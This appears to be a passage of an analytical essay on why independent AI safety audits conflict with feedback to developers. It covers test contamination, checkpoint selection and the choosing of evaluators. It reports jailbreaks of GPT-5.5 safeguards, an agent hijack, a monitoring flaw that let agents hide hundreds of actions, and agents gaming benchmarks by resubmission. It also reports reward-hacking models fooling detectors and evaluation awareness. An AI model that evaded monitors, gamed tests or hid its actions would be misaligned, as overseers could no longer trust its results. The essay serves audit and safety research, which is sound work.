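# Separating independent AI safety audits from feedback to developers when the findings affect release

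## What an independent audit is and how it differs from feedback to developers

Companies that build advanced AI models often let government institutes, nonprofit research groups and private firms test the models before release. These outside evaluators examine risks such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its users. Their work serves two purposes. An independent audit is an assessment by people outside the developer's control that gives others a verdict they can rely on. Developmental feedback is test results given to the developer so that it can change the model or its safeguards. The same evaluators often do both jobs on the same model within a few days, and each job interferes with the other.

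Suppose that a week before launch, an evaluator finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to write working attack code. The developer patches the safeguards, and when the evaluator runs the same test again, the model refuses. The attack no longer works on this version of the system, but the developer may have either repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked the phrasing it had seen, and the model would pass the test in both cases. An engineer who wanted to stop the attack can move on to the next one, but anyone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know which repair the developer made.

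A similar case occurred in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI reported in the system card, its published document about the model and its testing, that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the updates worked because the version it received had a configuration fault.

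OpenAI did have other evidence. Outside testers had run separate campaigns against the same safeguards, and the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. But OpenAI had also used the campaigns to check successive versions of the safeguards, so by launch it knew these attacks well. Blocking them all is therefore little evidence that the safeguards would stop a new attack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) seems fair in concluding that the public had only OpenAI's word to go on, while allowing that the updated safeguards might well hold.

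### The terms

In an evaluation, testers give a model questions, tasks or scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others look for bad behaviour. Evaluations can also examine a company's safety procedures, and these may not involve a model. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to break the safeguards.

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen says that "red teaming" can mean either open-ended probing for unforeseen harms or investigating one specific route of attack, and that "audit" is hardly better defined. Bogen suggests placing each exercise on two scales, scope and independence. Scope runs from broad exploration to checking a single true-or-false statement, and independence runs from the developer's own staff to outsiders with no contract. Feedback benefits from broad exploration because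 developers want to hear about faults they never thought to look for. An audit needs a scope closer to the true-or-false end because the auditor needs a specific claim to give a verdict on.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Which checkpoint an evaluator receives matters because it may differ from the version on sale. For GPT-5.5, AISI received one checkpoint that represented the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests, which let testers see what the model could do when it did not decline. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the strongest or worst behaviour a model is capable of, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on narrow cyber tasks and up to 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still improving at those limits, so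 the published scores probably understate what the model can do.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The release decision is whether to hold a model back or deploy it, inside the company or to the public, with or without conditions. For GPT-5.5, an internal OpenAI group found, without a vote from AISI, that the cyber safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

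### The two jobs side by side

In their pure forms the jobs differ on almost every practical point.

| | Independent audit | Developmental feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the client? | Whoever will rely on the verdict: the public, regulators, customers, a company board | The developer |
| What is the question? | Does the evidence support this claim about this model? | What is wrong, and how can we fix it? |
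| When does the work happen? | Once the version for release is settled | Throughout development, while changes are still cheap |
| Who picks the tests? | The evaluator | The developer, alone or with the evaluator |
| What does the developer hear? | The verdict and the reasons, but not test material that the evaluator will need again | Everything useful: prompts, transcripts, suggested repairs |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator, after redaction of confidential or dangerous detail | The developer decides |
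| What counts as success? | An accurate verdict, welcome or not | A better model or safeguard |

An audit often serves its readers, who cannot inspect the model, rather than whoever pays for it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), much of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators examine it on readers' behalf and share their evidence and conclusions.

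An independent audit and feedback to developers conflict over how much the developer is told. When a tester finds a flaw, good feedback gives the engineers the exact prompt and the full transcript immediately. But once they have them, that prompt is much less useful for testing whatever they build next. For each test, an evaluator can either hold it back, which slows repairs, or share it and write a new one for the audit's verdict.

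OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing that was almost purely feedback to the developer. Its purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities, and nobody was waiting for a verdict on the product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body like AISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

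New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against one specified measure of bias. Bogen points out that the results allow comparison between organisations, but the method is poorly suited to finding forms of discrimination that the measure does not cover. A sound audit can therefore miss a fault that unstructured probing would have found.

Actual audits of AI models differ from the table in some ways. OpenAI provided the malicious queries in AISI's test of GPT-5.5. Publication, which the table also covers, was still in dispute in late 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had promised them editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI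 said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

### How developers classify outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by what the outsider contributes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These three functions do not correspond exactly to independent auditing and feedback to developers.

In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own testing. The Forum lists three ways to do this. Replication means running the developer's tests again, usually only those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. This is audit work, and fairly independent, because the person repeating a test has no part in designing it. A methodology review examines whether a test measures what it is supposed to, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles.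 The Forum considers these reviews most valuable early, when the developer can still refine the test, but at that stage they are feedback. A holistic review examines the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to deploy, looking for unstated assumptions and for places where someone has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This is the fullest form of audit, but the Forum advises reviewers to work in repeated feedback cycles with the developer, which gradually makes them co-authors of the argument they are reviewing.

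Robustness assessments use the outsider's methods instead of the developer's. In an open-ended assessment, the evaluator chooses what to test and how. METR, a nonprofit, has its own task suites for measuring how much AI research a model can do unaided, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. Such work can support a verdict, provided that the tested model closely matches the one to be released. Adversarial testing, the Forum's term for red teaming, can be used for both feedback and audits, because it finds vulnerabilities for the developer to fix and gives others evidence of how easy they are to find. The Forum suggests giving testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they do not waste effort rediscovering them. This makes sense when the goal is to find new faults, but an auditor would want to test the known ones too.

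Supplementation, in which outside specialists provide knowledge that the developer's own staff lack, is feedback, or at least work for the developer. For example, biosecurity specialists might design tests for the company's internal use.

The Forum wants assessors, whatever their function, to show independent judgment and make actionable recommendations. Both demands are reasonable, but an evaluator who meets both and then tests the revised model is evaluating its own advice.

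OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists three forms of testing. One is independent evaluations, which are open-ended tests by outside teams that use their own methods and draw their own conclusions about a model. For GPT-5, these included METR's measurement of how long a task the model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit. Some teams tested versions with and without safety measures, and several could read the model's written reasoning. This is the closest of the three forms to an audit, but it falls short because the teams worked on early checkpoints and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

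OpenAI's methodology reviews are closer to feedback than to an audit. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups could afford to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise it. Over several weeks, the reviewers saw test records and made recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This was good practice and presumably improved the experiment. But because the reviewers helped shape the experiment, their later agreement with its result is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from people who had no part in it.

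The remaining form is probing by subject-matter experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that answers any request, even harmful ones. The experts tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The scores went into OpenAI's own assessment before deployment. The developer was therefore the client, even though the findings bore on whether to release the model, not how to fix it. OpenAI distinguishes this probing from red teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing particular safeguards and supplying data for new evaluations.

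### Why real projects mix the jobs

Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, draws finer distinctions in a post on the forum LessWrong. The one that comes up most often is between fact generation, such as attacking a safeguard and recording what happens, and evidence analysis, such as reading the company's results and judging what they imply about risk. Buck doubts that one project should do both, since the skills differ, and expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter once the risks are serious. Buck also distinguishes reviewers, who comment on a document the company wrote, from producers, who write their own.

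Evaluations also differ in whether they rely on secrets. An evaluator may publish a conclusion without the private information behind it, which Buck calls evidence-laundering, though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. The secrets can belong to the company or to the evaluator. Buck classes METR's and AISI's dangerous-capability tests as cases where the evaluator withholds information. Keeping test questions secret can strengthen an audit, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen, but readers then have to take more on trust.

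Buck also asks what an evaluator should do when a company will not disclose something. Assuming the worst rewards openness but can produce scores that insiders know to be wrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Making a best guess avoids this problem but lets companies benefit from withholding unfavorable information. Only audits face this choice, since a developer receiving feedback already knows what it has withheld. Buck's other axes are whether an assessment covers present risks or readiness for later ones, and whether it allows comparison between companies.

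Most projects that depend on a developer's cooperation serve as both audits and feedback. One of Buck's examples is David Rein's red-team exercise against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its models. Anthropic would want the results so it could fix the monitors, and outsiders would want them so they could tell whether the monitors work. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is closer to an audit, but Anthropic could still use the criticisms to write a stronger report next time.

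A pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI in July and August 2026 is the clearest example of mixing an audit with feedback. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes. The pilot was useful as feedback, but outside readers had only the developer's assurance that a known fault had been fixed, much as they had after the GPT-5.5 testing.

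### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and disclosures of other incidents followed. By the end of September Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and had signed a White House accord that included a pledge of outside assessment. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October. OpenAI named four assessors in November, but safety researchers quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) said the terms fell well short of the promise. The programme also mixed auditing with feedback to developers, and OpenAI calls both Apollo Research, which does the first, and Goodfire, which does the second, independent assessors. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI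 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will assess four stated claims about whether models work against their developers and will publish two reports. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training runs, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

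## Why a test used to improve a model stops being good evidence about it

A test result is evidence about a model only if a worse model would probably have got a different result. When developers use a test to improve a model, they weaken this evidence because they make a pass more likely whether or not the model has become safer. They can train the model on the test, choose among several versions by their scores, or fix only the failures that the test reveals. Evaluators call a test held-out if nobody has used its content or results to train, adjust or select the model.

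### Training on the test

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers intend, and one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that nine in ten aligned models pass and nine in ten misaligned models fail. But a slight change to a misaligned model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would make it pass. Alignment researchers have argued over this thought experiment because the developer can use the test in two ways that look similar but give very different results.

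A developer can save the test for the end of training. The developer picks an idea, trains a model, tests it, and starts again with another idea if the model fails. Suppose that of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

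Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 9 to 9 after a pass, a probability of 50%. The method is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six to get one that passes.

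The other way is to build the test into training by penalising the model whenever it fails. Training then adjusts each model until it passes. Nearly all the misaligned models end up passing along with the aligned ones, because they needed only a slight change. The ratio in the formula falls to about 1, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. This figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. Nobody can be sure how training will change the models, and the penalty might make some misaligned ones aligned.

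In both cases the developer can truthfully report that the model passed a 90% accurate test. An outsider who hears only that can't tell whether the chance that the model is aligned is 50% or 10%, so an auditor also has to find out how the developer used the test.

Real tests are weaker than this, and aligned models may be rarer. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing a test saved for the end raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Using a poor test carefully doesn't make it a good one. The thought experiment still supports the narrower claim that a developer who detects misalignment can start again with a different idea. Some people think the only options are to stop work or train against the detector. Several weak tests can also give stronger evidence together. If five tests each double the odds and make their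 mistakes independently, passing all five raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 24%.

The original argument also assumes that the candidates are independent. The forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that argument, calls this assumption very unrealistic. The same people probably came up with all the ideas, so the ideas may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model fails the test, the odds of alignment drop from 1:9 to 1:81. If the second model passes, they return to 1:9. An auditor who hears about the pass but not the earlier failure would put the chance of alignment at 50%, when it is really 10%.

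Training a model on material that resembles a test can raise its score on that test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts with automated scoring, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the models improved little on other tasks, so the gain still came mostly where the training data resembled the test.

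### Choosing among versions by their scores

A developer can also spoil a test without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose a training run leaves 20 checkpoints, and each would fail 5% of the cases the test samples from. The developer tries each checkpoint on its own random sample of 200 cases. The checkpoints fail 10 cases on average, but the best of the 20 will typically fail only four or five by chance, for a reported failure rate of a little over 2%. That checkpoint is no better than the others, and it should fail about 10 of 200 new cases.

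If the developer must show a failure rate of 3% or less, a single checkpoint from this group has about a 12% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 93%. A larger test reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 cases per checkpoint, the best score would still be around 4%.

Real checkpoints usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest score tends to be better as well as luckier. Choosing a model by its score is therefore sensible, but the winning score still overstates how good the model is, and the developer needs a fresh test to find out by how much.

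Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, in data covering two million comparisons and 243 models. Some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 over the first three months of 2025. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

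Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can submit many versions and keep the best score benefits from noise, so the overlap doesn't make the practice harmless. The size of the advantage is less clear. The paper's simulations put it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena said the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

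Arena's better argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually reduce the effect of early luck on its score. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Its April 2026 policy also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model Arena tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. An audit before release has no new votes to correct a lucky score, so the score stays uncorrected unless the auditor runs new cases on the chosen checkpoint.

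### Repairing only what the test reveals

GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from OpenAI's external testing campaigns, but such a result is hard to interpret. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses and testers find 20 of them. If the developer blocks only those 20, all the testers' attacks will fail when repeated, although 80 weaknesses remain. The attacks would also fail if the developer had fixed the underlying fault and removed all 100 weaknesses.

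A new search can distinguish the two. If the testers had a one-in-five chance of finding each weakness, a second team of equal skill would find about 16 of the remaining 80. In practice it would probably find fewer, because the first team will have found the easiest ones. The drop from the first team's 20 is a real gain against attackers of ordinary skill, but a much smaller one than the perfect score on the old attacks suggests.

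Even a repair that goes beyond the known cases can leave a fault that the usual test doesn't detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to correct the misalignment by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that made the setting resemble the original coding task, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were misaligned.

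The same pattern appeared with a different set of benign examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Bad answers were rare even with the coding prompt, so the treatment helped. The training examples showed good behaviour in general rather than correcting particular test answers, so this is a milder case than a developer patching known failures one by one. Still, anyone relying on the standard test would have thought the fault was gone.

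### How well held-out tests keep their value

The usual remedy is to improve the model with one set of tests and judge it with another. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used this approach on a large scale. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores, a process known as hill-climbing.

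The scores came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents, using the operating system to block access to it. This benchmark measured the same fault in a different way. For prompt injection, for example, the agents improved the model on direct attacks, while the hidden benchmark tested the model as it operated software tools.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one on the benchmarks they optimized, depending on the fault. More importantly, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, so improving a model against several varied tests had changed more than its answers to those tests.

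When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement mostly failed to carry over to others. A team of agents working on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Chen and colleagues then tested the team's best method on two prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not optimized against. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, scoring −11.9%. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimizing against a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

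The agents in these experiments never saw the test questions, but they knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on, could read the literature about them, and received a score after each attempt. That was enough for them to produce methods that worked on one benchmark and hardly anywhere else. An auditor who keeps the questions secret but reports a new score after every change to the model therefore still gives the developer a way to tune the model to the test.

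The study also shows how easily a test can stop being held out. Before the last round of checks, the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge made it part of the selection process. For their final test, they relied on Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model, because they had not used its results to select anything. In a separate experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent optimized directly for Petri's scores. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, but some of that 65% may be specific to Petri's scenarios.

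In the main experiments, moving from the middle of the agents' leaderboard to the top showed little benefit on Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues compared only four methods for each of the two faults and treat the question as open. Luck is one plausible explanation, since a winner chosen from about 150 attempts will usually have had some.

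Some agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission. One of the 26 reached the top three on its leaderboard, which no other kind of cheating did.

Keeping a test out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In 2026, researchers trained a small open model on coding tasks where it could cheat by writing code that just returned the expected answer. They penalised the model whenever one detector flagged its work as suspicious. Several other detectors scored the same work but didn't affect training. Some were language models that read what the model wrote, and others were probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity.

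Sometimes even detectors that had played no part in the model's training came to rate its cheating as less suspicious. In some runs those detectors also became worse at telling cheating from honest work, occasionally because the honest work had started to look suspicious too. In other runs they told the two apart as well as before or better, and the strongest language-model detector was hard to fool. If a detector rates everything as less suspicious but still ranks cheating above honest work, an evaluator can compensate by lowering the alarm threshold, but a new threshold won't help if the detector can no longer separate the two.

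The experiments covered one model, one kind of task and a modest number of runs, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen at a large developer. But they undermine the assumption that a test is independent just because nobody trained on it. The calculation in which five weak tests raised 1% to 24% depends on the tests making separate mistakes, and training against one can apparently make them share mistakes. An auditor can look for this problem by running the held-out test several times during training, but if the developer acts on the results, the test is no longer held out.

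### Why a failure still counts

Failure on a test is still evidence of misalignment after the developer has trained on that test. Suppose that 10% of models are aligned, and that after this training, aligned models fail the test 1% of the time and misaligned models 10% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned only to about 11%, while a failure lowers it to about 1%. Most models pass whether or not they are aligned, so a pass provides little information, but a model that fails does so despite the developer's efforts to make it pass.

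If an attack gets a model to write working malicious code, the safeguard can be broken, regardless of how the developer used that attack before. An auditor can therefore reuse the developer's own tests as a first check, counting any failure as a finding but looking further if the model passes. Even a pass on a held-out test can mislead, because the model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

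However, a good model can sometimes fail a test because the scoring is faulty. A badly chosen test can even favor a misaligned model over an aligned one. The post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that makes some small errors will admit to them and score badly, while a misaligned one can score well by admitting nothing. An auditor should check that a good model would have passed before treating a failure as strong evidence against the model.

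### Whether withholding results makes models less safe

Withholding an audit result from developers may leave the model more dangerous than it needed to be, because they can't fix a fault they don't know about. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that one benefit of detecting misalignment is that developers can look for ways to remove it by working, or even training, against the detector. They can't do this with a test that the auditor keeps private.

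*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also makes a stronger version of the objection, which is that training on a test can be worthwhile even though it makes the test worse. The chance that a model that passes is aligned depends both on what share of models were aligned before the test and on how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If training on the test makes enough models aligned, the gain can outweigh the damage to the test. The following numbers are invented, but they show that the gain can be larger or smaller than the damage.

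| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | How much a pass multiplies the odds | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Used in training, large improvement | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Used in training, modest improvement | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Used in training, no improvement | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The objection is right about many of a developer's tests. If training on a test really triples the share of aligned models, the developer should train on it. But someone has to find out which row of the table applies, and after that training the test's results can't show whether 30% of models are aligned or still only 10%. More passes could mean that more models are aligned, or only that more misaligned models have learned to pass. Finding out takes another test that the developer hasn't used. The post itself advises against training on a test whose only purpose is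 measurement, which includes the tests in an independent audit.

An auditor doesn't have to withhold every test. It can give the developer most of them, preferably a varied set, and keep a few for the verdict. In the automated-researcher study, the models improved on the hidden benchmark even though the agents never had access to it, so withholding that test didn't stop the repair from reaching the behaviour it measured. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare their agents with others that could also optimise against the hidden benchmark, so they couldn't tell whether withholding it reduced the improvement. If a held-out test reveals something dangerous, the auditor should tell the developer, and will then need new tests to check the fix.

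The objection to saving a test for the end is strongest when there is only one good test for a serious fault and the developer can afford only one training run. Saving the test is useful when a failure leads the developer to train another model, restrict this one or hold it back. If the developer will release the model whatever the result, giving the engineers the test from the start would probably make the public safer.

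## Choosing and paying evaluators, and keeping advisers apart from auditors

How far a held-out test can be trusted depends on who runs it. An evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill can keep the questions secret and still go easy on the model, for example by stopping elicitation early or describing a bad result too mildly. Anyone choosing an auditor therefore has to weigh its expertise and access against how much it depends on the developer.

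### The available evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some took funding from developers they had helped to evaluate.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Knows the model and its training best | Nearly complete | Employed by the developer, and managers can overrule it |
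| Internal audit function | Strong on procedures and controls, usually weaker on models | Broad | Employed or hired by the developer, but reports to the board |
| Non-profit | Often deep in one field, such as biology | Whatever the developer grants | May take no fees, but needs the developer's models and goodwill |
| Commercial firm | Varies, but can hire quickly | Whatever the contract grants | The developer is a client and may buy other services too |
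| Government institute | National security, including cyberattacks and intelligence analysis | Mostly voluntary | Takes no fees, but answers to politicians |

An internal safety team is well suited to giving developers feedback because it can act on a fault the day it finds one, but it can't independently judge a product its employer wants to sell.

Internal audit is common in banks and listed companies but still unusual at AI developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that checks a company's governance, risk management and internal controls and reports directly to the board. It could examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or how the company makes decisions. Checking models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists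 and the results soon go out of date. Checking decision-making costs less, and the results stay valid for longer. An internal auditor is therefore probably most useful for checking whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether staff gave outside auditors everything the company had promised.

A company can run internal audit with its own staff, outsource it, or have an internal head bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the third option offers the most flexibility. None of these is an independent audit, because even an outsourced team answers to the board of the company it examines. Reporting to the board also offers little protection if the founder controls the board.

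Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with security expertise that helped the company improve its defences. But they can face political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. President Trump had already signalled that he would leave AI companies to police themselves, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An institute that answers to the White House might hesitate to publish a finding that supports regulation.

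Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models outside government, according to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with developers during their careers. A rule against auditors having any connection to developers would leave hardly anyone to do the work, so audits need more specific safeguards.

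### Threats to independence

Developers usually choose their own auditors, so they can pick an evaluator known for mild conclusions, or hire several and publish only the most favourable report. Even if every evaluator is honest, the most favourable report will usually make the model look safer than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Having someone else assign the auditor would be a stronger safeguard. At a minimum, the developer should name every evaluator it hired, including those whose reports it didn't publish.

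Fees give an evaluator a reason to please whoever pays. The danger is clearest when payment depends on the verdict, which Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid a harsh report, because losing that client could put it out of business. Capping the share of income from any one client would help, as would payment in full before testing starts.

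Evaluators who own shares in a developer have a stake in its success. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't sell for some time. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation.

A rival developer's stake in the evaluator can matter too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still holds the stake. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an association of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, would require Goodfire only to disclose such a stake. American heart specialists have a stricter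 rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

The hope of repeat work affects even evaluators who charge nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the project. It let them withdraw without public disclosure, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the influence, but readers could not have detected it from the findings alone.

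In October 2026, SecureBio faced the same pressure at an earlier stage. It was reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That gave SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, though Anthropic may simply have wanted to test a new partner before trusting it with more.

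One safeguard is a fixed term that the developer can't cut short, followed by mandatory rotation to another evaluator. An evaluator that can't be rehired has less to gain from being lenient. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, which the UK already requires for auditors of listed companies. But there are few qualified AI evaluators, so the next one may know much less about the model.

Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer, or may have just left a job there. One evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026 had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures. Under AEF-1, evaluators are asked only whether their staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so METR could correctly answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

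Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A long ban would shrink an already small field, but an evaluator negotiating for a job with a developer should have no part in judging that developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's policy for less obvious cases: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR applies the test to itself.

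### Why advisers should not grade their own repairs

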